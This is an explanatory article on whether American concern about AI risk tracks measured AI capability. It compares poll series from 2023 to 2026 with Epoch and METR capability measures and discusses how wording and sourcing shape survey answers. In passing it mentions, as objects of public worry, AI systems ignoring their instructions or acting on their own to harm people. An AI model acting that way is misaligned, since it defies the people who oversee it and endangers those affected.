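# Does public concern about AI risk follow what AI can do, or who is believed about the future?

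## What it would mean for concern to track capability

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry about AI that people report in surveys. Pollsters ask about it in many ways, such as whether AI does more harm than good, whether it will take jobs, and whether people could lose control of it. Capability is what AI systems can do, as measured by tests, regardless of what anyone says about them. One common view is that people worry more as AI becomes more capable. Another is that worry depends mostly on who is talking about AI and whom the public believes.

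Since 2023, the polling company Gallup and Bentley University have asked American adults each spring about AI's overall effect. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), rose to 39% in 2026. AI systems improved throughout this period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model available scored about 126 at the time of the 2023 survey, 147 at the 2025 survey and 162 at the 2026 survey. Epoch AI also found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while concern was falling.

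So concern returned to where it started, while capability kept increasing. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each gain in capability adds a little worry, but several others remain possible. Choosing between them requires looking at how facts about AI systems come to affect people's survey answers.

### From an AI system to a poll answer

Suppose a company releases a model that writes working software from a short description. Programmers who use it and colleagues whose work it takes over learn about the change by the short route, direct experience.

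Almost everyone else hears about the model from other people. Researchers test it and forecast what its successors will do. They disagree, so editors, officials and audiences have to decide whose judgement about the future to trust, and the experts compete for that trust. The company wants to sell its product and its critics want to advance their cause, so each has reason to publicise some forecasts and ignore others. Journalists turn a few of the competing claims into stories. A well-known scientist or a party leader takes a position, and people with no time to study the matter adopt it. Finally, a pollster asks a question in fixed words, and the respondent has to fit a vague unease into one of three answers (more harm, more good, or equal amounts of both).

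Information about the model can survive this process, but it can also be understated, exaggerated, or lost and replaced by something else.

### Smoke, a smoke alarm and a rumour of fire

Direct tracking means that people's concern changes because they themselves observe changes in what AI can do, as a cook becomes worried after smelling smoke in the kitchen.

Mediated tracking means that concern changes because people believe others whose views respond to capability. Similarly, someone woken by a smoke alarm has good evidence of a fire they haven't seen or smelled, because the alarm goes off when there is smoke and mostly stays quiet when there is none.

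Concern is decoupled from capability when it changes for reasons that would apply even if capability stayed the same. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. The risk described in the message grew as it was passed on, although the topic itself had not changed.

Concern that doesn't track capability can still be warranted. People who run out of a theatre because of a rumour do the right thing if the theatre is on fire. But an outsider can't tell from their running whether there is a fire, because they would have run either way. Concern can also fall for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

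A line of bookkeeping keeps the three patterns apart:

ΔC ≈ a·ΔK + (b·c·d)·ΔK + e·ΔX

Here ΔC is the change in concern and ΔK is the change in capability. The coefficient a is how strongly people react to what they observe themselves. On the long route, b is how far experts' views respond to capability, c is how far the messages that reach the public respond to experts' views, and d is how far people's worry responds to those messages. ΔX covers everything else that can alter worry, such as an election or a film, and e is its weight. The first term is direct tracking, the second is mediated tracking, and the third is decoupling.

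The long route is fragile because b, c and d multiply. If each of them is one half, only an eighth of the original change remains at the end. If experts repeat the same forecast whatever the test results, b is zero and so is the whole term, no matter how careful journalists are or how closely people read. A real change in concern will usually mix all three terms, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributed.

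### The social amplification of risk

The standard framework for the long route comes from research on nuclear power and toxic waste. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public alarm. Their example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They judged that the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power.

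They borrowed their central idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives signals, strengthens some, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new message. In their account, the "stations" that do this to news of a risk include the scientist who assesses it, public agencies, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and friends and co-workers. In the first stage, information spreads, and its effect depends on how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what images it calls up. In the second, people interpret what they have heard. They use mental shortcuts and their own values, follow the groups they belong to, attach a stigma to places or technologies, and ask what an event suggests about the future.

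Kasperson and colleagues use the term "signal value" for what an event suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. But a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the system. That reaction may be reasonable, since a minor accident can be strong evidence about later and larger ones.

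Amplification in this sense also covers cases where the public response to a risk is weakened. The authors list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest.

Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, although the amplification metaphor suggests one. They argue that amplification can correct technical assessments that leave out fairness, loss of trust and other indirect harms. Even if they are right about risk, we can still ask whether concern follows capability, because a test score does not depend on how the public feels about it.

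The framework has so many stations and mechanisms that it can accommodate almost any result after the event. In the Gallup figures, the fall from 40% to 31% becomes attenuation and the return to 39% becomes amplification, but these labels don't explain either change. The paper that introduced the framework called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public responses.

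### Why "social" does not mean "inaccurate"

Most of what anyone justifiably believes about technology comes from other people. Airline passengers rely on others to inspect the engines, as patients do to test their drugs. Kasperson and colleagues include among their high-signal events the report that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting the ozone layer. People could not feel the ozone thinning, so those who worried about it relied on chemists, instruments and newspapers, and they were right to worry.

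Some evidence suggests that this holds beyond single cases. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of media coverage and public response across 128 hazard events, concluded that social processes substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts, but that this amplification appeared to vary systematically with the characteristics of the risks. Public reaction therefore still carried information about the hazards. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because the study covered events that had already occurred, while the gravest fears about AI concern events that have not.

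A smoke alarm, unlike a rumour, would have stayed silent if there were no smoke. Listeners can rarely check directly whether a source would have done the same, so they rely on its reputation and on the information that reaches them. Researchers have named three of the ways this shapes opinion.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think about and consider important, rather than on what they conclude about them. Repeated stories about one danger draw attention to it and away from others. Kasperson and colleagues cite work showing that people's estimates of the main causes of death correlated with the amount of coverage each cause received.

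Framing means presenting an issue so that the audience gives some aspects more weight than others. A chatbot in a classroom can be described as a patient tutor or as a machine for cheating, and both descriptions may be accurate. Something similar can happen before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a fumigant, ethylene dibromide, mainly as a contaminant of food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. As a result, the public heard from the start about tainted food and water but nothing about the air.

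An elite cue is a signal from a prominent expert, leader or party that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. According to Kasperson and colleagues, people may well notice and believe a message from a group of Nobel laureates when they would ignore or doubt a press release from the nuclear industry, and a prestigious source can make up for trivial content for a while. Following a cue is sensible when prestigious sources are accurate, but listeners can't easily tell when they aren't.

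The patterns are hard to tell apart in practice. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. The association became popular after the last quarter of 2014 and was mostly with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It was set off by experts taking public positions rather than by disasters, which counts against direct tracking, at least among Twitter users. But machine learning was also advancing in those years, so the finding fits either of the other two patterns. If the experts spoke up because of that progress, the rise fits the smoke alarm pattern. If they would have said the same things anyway, it was decoupled from capability.

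### What each pattern predicts

The patterns differ in when concern should move, in whom, and in whether people who face the same technology should come apart.

| Pattern | When concern moves | Among whom | Groups facing the same technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tracking | Soon after people meet a new ability or a failure | Those who use the systems or live with their effects | Move in similar ways, whatever their politics or newspapers |
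| Mediated tracking | After experts revise their views in the light of tests or incidents, with a delay while the news spreads | Those who hear the experts and trust them, users or not | May diverge if they trust different sources, but converge if all those sources follow the evidence |
| Decoupling | After campaigns, elections, films or public quarrels, with no change in capability needed | Those whom the campaign, party or story reaches | Can diverge widely and stay apart |

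These predictions are less clear-cut in practice than in a table. A partisan gap, for instance, can arise when concern is decoupled from capability in only one party, because its supporters trust a source that does not follow the evidence while the other party's supporters trust one that does. The gap alone is not enough to identify which party is tracking capability, so the sources have to be examined too.

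A person who expected rapid progress in 2023, and was already worried about it, has no reason to worry more when the progress arrives. Such a person's concern should follow surprises in capability, so it could stay flat while capability grows and still track it very well.

Concern that tracks capability does not always rise. Better systems make fewer mistakes, which is a reason to worry less about mistakes, but they can also do more of people's work, which is a reason to worry more about jobs. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience of a hazard can reassure people, as driving does, or alarm them, as floods do. When the Gallup figure fell in 2024, a senior partner at Gallup linked the fall to Americans' growing familiarity with AI, in a statement published by Bentley University (2024). Familiarity kept growing, but by 2026 concern had grown too. To say which way concern should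 have moved, we need to know what people were concerned about.

### Three objects of concern

Polls mix at least three kinds of concern about AI. One is about everyday harms that people can meet now, such as wrong answers, fraud, surveillance or an unfair decision by an automated system. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 55% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their "day-to-day life", while 34% expected more good. This kind of concern can track capability directly, since people can notice when a tool fails them. But performance is only part of what they judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found more support for AI where people see it as helping human experts, as in medical diagnosis, than where they see it as replacing judgement or threatening civil liberties. People may also trust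 a diagnostic system because they trust the health service that uses it.

People can see some job loss for themselves. A translator, for example, may get less and less work. But surveys usually ask for a forecast about a whole economy. Gallup asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. Respondents' own workplaces give them little evidence about that, so they have to base most of their answer on other sources.

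Nobody has direct experience of AI causing human extinction or a catastrophic loss of control. People can observe events with signal value, such as a system that ignores its instructions, but concluding from these that humanity is at risk takes an argument, and nearly everyone gets that argument from someone else. Concern about extinction must therefore rest largely on mediated tracking, decoupling, or both. Researchers have also studied this concern least. Biały and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2025, found that the empirical studies they reviewed almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

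Gallup's harm-or-good question mentions none of the three. Gallup (2025) suggested that people who see more harm than good may partly have jobs in mind. But between 2023 and 2025, the share who saw more harm fell by nine points, while the share who expected job losses fell only from 75% to 73%. Americans had therefore become calmer mostly about something other than employment.

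## What survey answers about AI risk measure

Someone who answers Gallup's harm-or-good question has to decide on the spot what "harm" means, and may never have thought about the question before. Political scientists had studied how people answer such questions long before anyone polled the public about AI.

### Where an answer comes from

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, examined interviews in which researchers asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that many respondents switched sides between interviews although the overall totals barely moved. Respondents' 1960 answers matched their 1956 answers about as well as their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have changed more over four years than over two. Converse concluded that on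 some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random.

John Zaller gave a gentler explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons that favour one answer or another. When an interviewer calls, they average the few that come to mind, which tend to be ones they met recently. Suppose a woman has six worrying thoughts about AI and four reassuring ones, and three of the ten come to mind at random. Most of the three will be worrying in two interviews out of three, so she will report worry that often without changing her mind. If she then picks up two more worrying thoughts from the news, she will report worry in about three interviews out of four.

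We learn little about this woman from one answer, but if a thousand people like her are surveyed repeatedly, about 670 will report worry each time. The total can therefore stay steady while many people change their answers, and a change in the total may reflect that week's news.

Answers about AI risk seem to depend partly on how the question is asked. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and 46% that AI would. Anyone who worries about extinction by nuclear weapons ought to worry about extinction, so these answers can't all reflect settled opinions. Naming a cause seems to have brought to mind worries that the general question had not.

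The number of people who appear to have an opinion also depends on the answers they can choose from. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% took a positive view, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Three weeks later, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Approval is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in three weeks, so the second question probably got undecided people to take a side, and more of them chose good than bad.

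### One third, or nearly three quarters

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, three national polls included a question about AI and the end of humanity. The research firm Public First ran the earliest for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later, and the ABC poll came last. The table describes the questions as Quinnipiac's release and the news reports do.

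| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | What people judged | Headline figure | Answers counted in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | "Almost certain" (17%), "significant" (20%), moderate (26%) |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) |
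| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults, panel recruited by random sampling | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | "High risk" only |

Politico's figure is almost double ABC's, but most of the gap depends on which answers each total includes. Without the 26% who called the risk moderate, Politico's figure would be 37%, four points above ABC's. Chance could easily produce a gap of about three points between samples of this size, and the polls were four weeks apart. Wording and cut-offs could therefore account for nearly all of the difference. To confirm that they did, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of one sample.

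Quinnipiac's total also shrinks, to 38%, when the "somewhat concerned" are left out. In each of the three polls, then, between 33% and 38% of respondents chose the strongest answers. Some of this similarity may be coincidence, since people can be very concerned about a risk they don't consider high. Still, it suggests that the headlines differ mainly because of how the middle answers are counted.

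Articles that describe the total in words often omit that it includes people who chose "moderate" on a scale from no risk to near certainty. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that 63% said there was a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news article, reports that the same 63% see a serious threat to humanity. The title of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, goes furthest, because respondents who chose "moderate" did not report terror and may not feel any.

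It is also unclear what sort of catastrophe respondents had in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Some of those who told Politico that AI could destroy humanity were presumably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government with a powerful tool, rather than a system that had escaped control.

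### Concerned, likely or worried

YouGov's 2023 poll asked people "how concerned, if at all" they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that people could take "concerned" to mean how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mix of these. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully say "very concerned", because the end of humanity would be very bad.

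YouGov's own figures support the objection. In its poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. These figures would be much closer if concern only reflected how likely people thought an event was. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%, so a reader could easily treat the two questions as interchangeable.

Rethink Priorities asked about these meanings separately in a poll of 2,444 American adults the same month. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about negative effects of AI. When respondents were asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% nuclear war.

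The time limit can't explain all of the large drop from YouGov's 44% to 22% or 9%. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer and left it out of these totals, while some people with the same small probability in mind may have told YouGov "somewhat likely". The samples differed too. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers from an online research platform, then adjusted the results statistically to match the population.

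The survey also tested whether embarrassment kept people from admitting their fear, by asking respondents to guess what share of Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. Respondents may have understated their own fear a little or overestimated other people's.

Wording can matter even more when it changes how people picture AI. A Monmouth University poll from early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities used different wording and offered more answer options, and got 48%. It couldn't determine what caused the difference, but suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile.

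Some changes of wording have little effect. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders, and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. Random assignment makes this much better evidence about wording than a comparison between polling companies. But all three versions described the same proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how answers shift when the claim itself changes, as it does between "could threaten" and "will cause".

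Concern about AI also held steady when YouGov changed the order of its questions. Its first poll asked about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll moved that question later and first asked about extinction in general, yet 46% were at least somewhat concerned in both polls. The total was very stable, even if some respondents were choosing answers at random, as Converse described.

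### Worry without priority

The salience of an issue is how highly people rank its importance relative to other issues. The magazine The Argument measured both salience and expectation in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues.

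A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI among their top issues. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and listed AI. Most of the 6% who listed AI therefore did not expect extinction, so they must have chosen it because of other worries, or hopes, about AI.

Voters can name only two issues, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they don't care about AI risk. A person who can't pay the rent this month may sincerely expect AI to end humanity in 2060 and still put housing first. Others may think there is nothing a politician could do about it. Many of the 27% may also have formed the expectation when they heard the question and forgotten it soon afterwards, as Converse would have suspected.

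Rethink Priorities' figures offer some support to both views. More people expected extinction within 50 years than within 10, as we would expect if the danger feels distant to them. The low level of daily worry is what we would expect if people seldom think about their belief between polls. To distinguish the two explanations, pollsters would need to interview the same people again, perhaps six months later, and see whether those who had expected extinction still did.

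Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans. This is only an analogy, but Zaller's account gives a reason to expect something similar. People who have thought little about a subject hold few considerations, so a few new ones can change their answers.

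Question format affects measures of salience as much as measures of worry. People who rate each issue separately can call all of them important, but people who can list only two have to choose. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce, and that most also gave high importance to the environment and the economy.

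Even the number of answers respondents can pick affects how many name a given risk. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, where respondents could pick one cause of extinction, 8% picked a pandemic. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they could pick up to three, 26% did. Americans may have become more afraid of pandemics between the two polls, but the two extra choices are the simpler explanation.

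This makes it difficult to say whether AI had become more salient by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The gap between that figure and The Argument's 6% five months earlier may not reflect a rise in salience, because the exit poll was about data centres rather than AI in general, and voters could count them as a major factor without ranking them above anything else. Earlier CBS polling had traced much of the opposition to data centres to their effects on the environment and resources. People who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres nearby, so the two subjects overlap, but a voter who opposes a local data centre doesn't necessarily expect AI to cause extinction.

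In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many Americans had therefore heard the argument for one by then, regardless of how high a priority they considered AI.

### Polls with a client in mind

Pollsters can produce all these effects by accident or on purpose. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democratic campaigns, was accused of using them on purpose in a report on AI and the cost of living. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* called the report a Democratic messaging document because its last slide identified which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats".

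The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology and is partly funded by technology companies. Its critique ends by promoting its own agenda for workers who lose their jobs. Despite these interests, it quotes enough of the questionnaire for readers to judge some of its complaints.

One question asked respondents to choose between "providing help for American workers", even at the expense of technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF is right that the answers reveal little about people's views on AI policy. Someone who wants both retraining for workers and incentives for companies has no suitable answer, and hardly anyone will side with profits against workers. Similarly, 64% agreed that new technology makes an economy "already rigged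 for the elite" more unfair, but many of them may have been agreeing only that the economy is rigged.

Blue Rose also showed people a campaign advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far it moved them towards Democrats. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis. This kind of test can accurately measure how persuadable voters are, but their answers after seeing the advertisement are not evidence of what they believed before.

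ITIF's criticism of Blue Rose's headline is weaker, because the headline ITIF prefers is just as selective. Blue Rose emphasised the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would be "mostly harmful". ITIF would have led with a near-even split over AI's future, 44% optimistic to 41% pessimistic, which it says reflects "actual public sentiment". The two results are compatible, since a person can be hopeful about the AI that exists or is likely to exist soon and still think that a superintelligence would do harm.

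Polls conducted without a party client provide a partial check on Blue Rose's results. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and ITIF concedes that the underlying anxieties are real. Blue Rose was probably right that Americans worry about AI and work, but we can't tell from its loaded questions how much they worry or what they would give up to protect jobs.

### Which comparisons hold

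Fear of extinction can appear to have risen, stayed level or fallen since 2023, depending on which polls in this section are compared, but in each comparison below both the pollster and the question changed. Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points above the 46% who were concerned in YouGov's 2023 poll. Politico's 63% is almost level with the 61% who said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's future. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reported that earlier poll. The Argument's 27% is 17 points below the 44% who told YouGov in 2023 that extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely.

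Poll results can be soundly compared over time when the same pollster asks the same question, with the same answer options, of people recruited in the same way. Quinnipiac's question about harm in day-to-day life comes close to meeting these conditions. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected harm in March 2026, 11 points more than in April 2025. The figure was 53% in September. Other repeated polls moved less. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a 7-point rise over two years in the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, reported that the share worried about AI's increased use rose from 68% in 2023 to 73%. None of these repeated questions is about extinction.

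Small changes between polls may be due to chance, even when the question stays the same. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% saw a negative impact, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If August's sample was similar in size to September's 1,277 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

Answers from a single poll are also comparable if people used the same scale for each item. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came last of the five risks reported, at 33%. So most Americans who see a high risk of some kind from AI don't see a high risk of extinction.

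## Concern and capability compared year by year

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes most AI surveys as snapshots and two YouGov series as among the few sources that let researchers follow American attitudes over time. Pew Research Center, Gallup and Quinnipiac University have also each repeated a question about AI in at least two years. To see whether concern follows capability, we need a measure of capability that covers the same years.

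### Two yardsticks for capability

A single test can't measure several years of AI progress. Early models score close to zero, and once later models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 tests of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores reveal how much harder the second test is, which makes the old and new models comparable. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to all its models and tests at once, assuming that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve:

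expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reported that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation used no data on dates or computing power.

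The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, 130 points and GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, 150 points. A ten-point gain should represent an equally impressive advance anywhere on the scale, but it may not always make a model more useful or more dangerous by the same amount. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds models or tests, and developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to do well on popular tests.

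METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so METR times professionals on a set of tasks and runs each model on the same ones. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 121 minutes for o3 (April 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (later in 2025).

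A model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs are messier. Even within this set, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

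The horizon estimates are also imprecise. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks. Plausible values for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is therefore more useful for comparing 2023 with 2025 than for measuring progress in 2026.

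The two measures agree fairly well where both can be used. When Epoch AI launched its index, the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI rose by about 21 points between GPT-4 and o3, which implies about four doublings, and METR's figures imply about five. Growth also sped up on both measures in 2024, in April on the ECI and, according to Epoch AI, by 40% in October on the time horizon.

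### Four repeated questions

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the longest of these series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 version described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, and Pew has used the current wording since December 2022.

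The most useful series on concern about extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and a smaller sample that November (YouGov, 2023).

MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the result for December 2024. YouGov (2025) reported results for March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked again between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

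The table compares these with the harm-or-good questions from Gallup, which asks about AI overall, and Quinnipiac University (2026), which asks about day-to-day life. The last column gives the best ECI score at the time of each Pew survey, based on Epoch AI's published model scores and release dates.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | Best ECI score |
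|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (November) | – | – | – | below 126 |
| 2022 | 38% (December) | – | – | – | below 126 |
| 2023 | 52% (August) | 40% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | – | 126 |
| 2024 | 51% (August) | lower than in 2023 | 36% (December) | – | 130 |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 44% (April) | 148 |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% | 45% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) | 162.5 |

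The best ECI score rose by about 4 points between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys, 18 between 2024 and 2025, and 14.5 between 2025 and 2026. Over the same intervals, concern changed by −1, −1 and +2 percentage points. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so a change between two surveys of that size would have to exceed about 2.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the three did. From 2023 to 2025, the time horizon of the best model METR had measured grew about 35-fold, from 3.5 minutes to two hours, while Pew found no clear change in concern.

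Concern varied more in YouGov's extinction series, but it did not follow capability. In the six polls, concern was 46%, 43%, 36%, 37%, 43% and 45%. The best ECI scores at those times were about 126, 126, 137, 143, 148 and at least 154. The correlation between the two is close to zero because concern fell and then recovered while the scores rose.

YouGov's smaller polls are also less precise than Pew's. The 2026 poll had 1,099 respondents and a margin of error of 3.8 points, so two such polls have to differ by more than about five points for the change to exceed sampling error. The fall from 43% to 36% and the rise from 37% to 43% are large enough, but the last rise, from 43% to 45%, isn't. The question also moved from third of three in April 2023 to the end of a long questionnaire about AI in 2026, which had already mentioned deepfakes, weapons and surveillance.

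The polls asked different questions but seem to show a common pattern. Concern rose sharply in the first half of 2023. It then fell until late 2024 or early 2025 in the Gallup and YouGov polls, and has risen since in those two and in Quinnipiac's. Pew's figures are consistent with this pattern but barely show it.

Age groups also moved in opposite directions, which national averages don't show. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The share among all adults was almost the same in both years, so older Americans must, on average, have become less negative, even though they lived through the same advances in AI.

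### Jobs moved more consistently

The most recent trend is clearer in questions about employment. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's. Pew, which asks about the next 20 years, found a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans told YouGov that AI would decrease the number of jobs in their own industry. By June 2025 only 31% did, although the best ECI score had risen by about 18 points. The figure was back up to 41% by April 2026. The later rise would make sense if people had noticed that AI could do more kinds of work, but that wouldn't explain the earlier fall.

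Workers' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed in YouGov's polls. The share concerned that AI could cost them their job, hours or pay was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Quinnipiac asks a narrower question, whether AI may make the respondent's job obsolete, and found 24% very or somewhat concerned in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Both pollsters found little change up to 2025, but Quinnipiac then found a nine-point rise, compared with one point in YouGov's polls.

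### The jump of 2023

Pew's only large increase in concern, from 38% to 52%, occurred between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. Over the same months, the share who felt equally concerned and excited dropped from 46% to 36%, and the share who felt more excited dropped from 15% to 10%. Most of the net change therefore came from the middle group.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to attract worldwide attention, about two weeks before the December survey, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Capability, public access and news coverage increased together, so we can't tell from Pew's figures alone which of them mattered.

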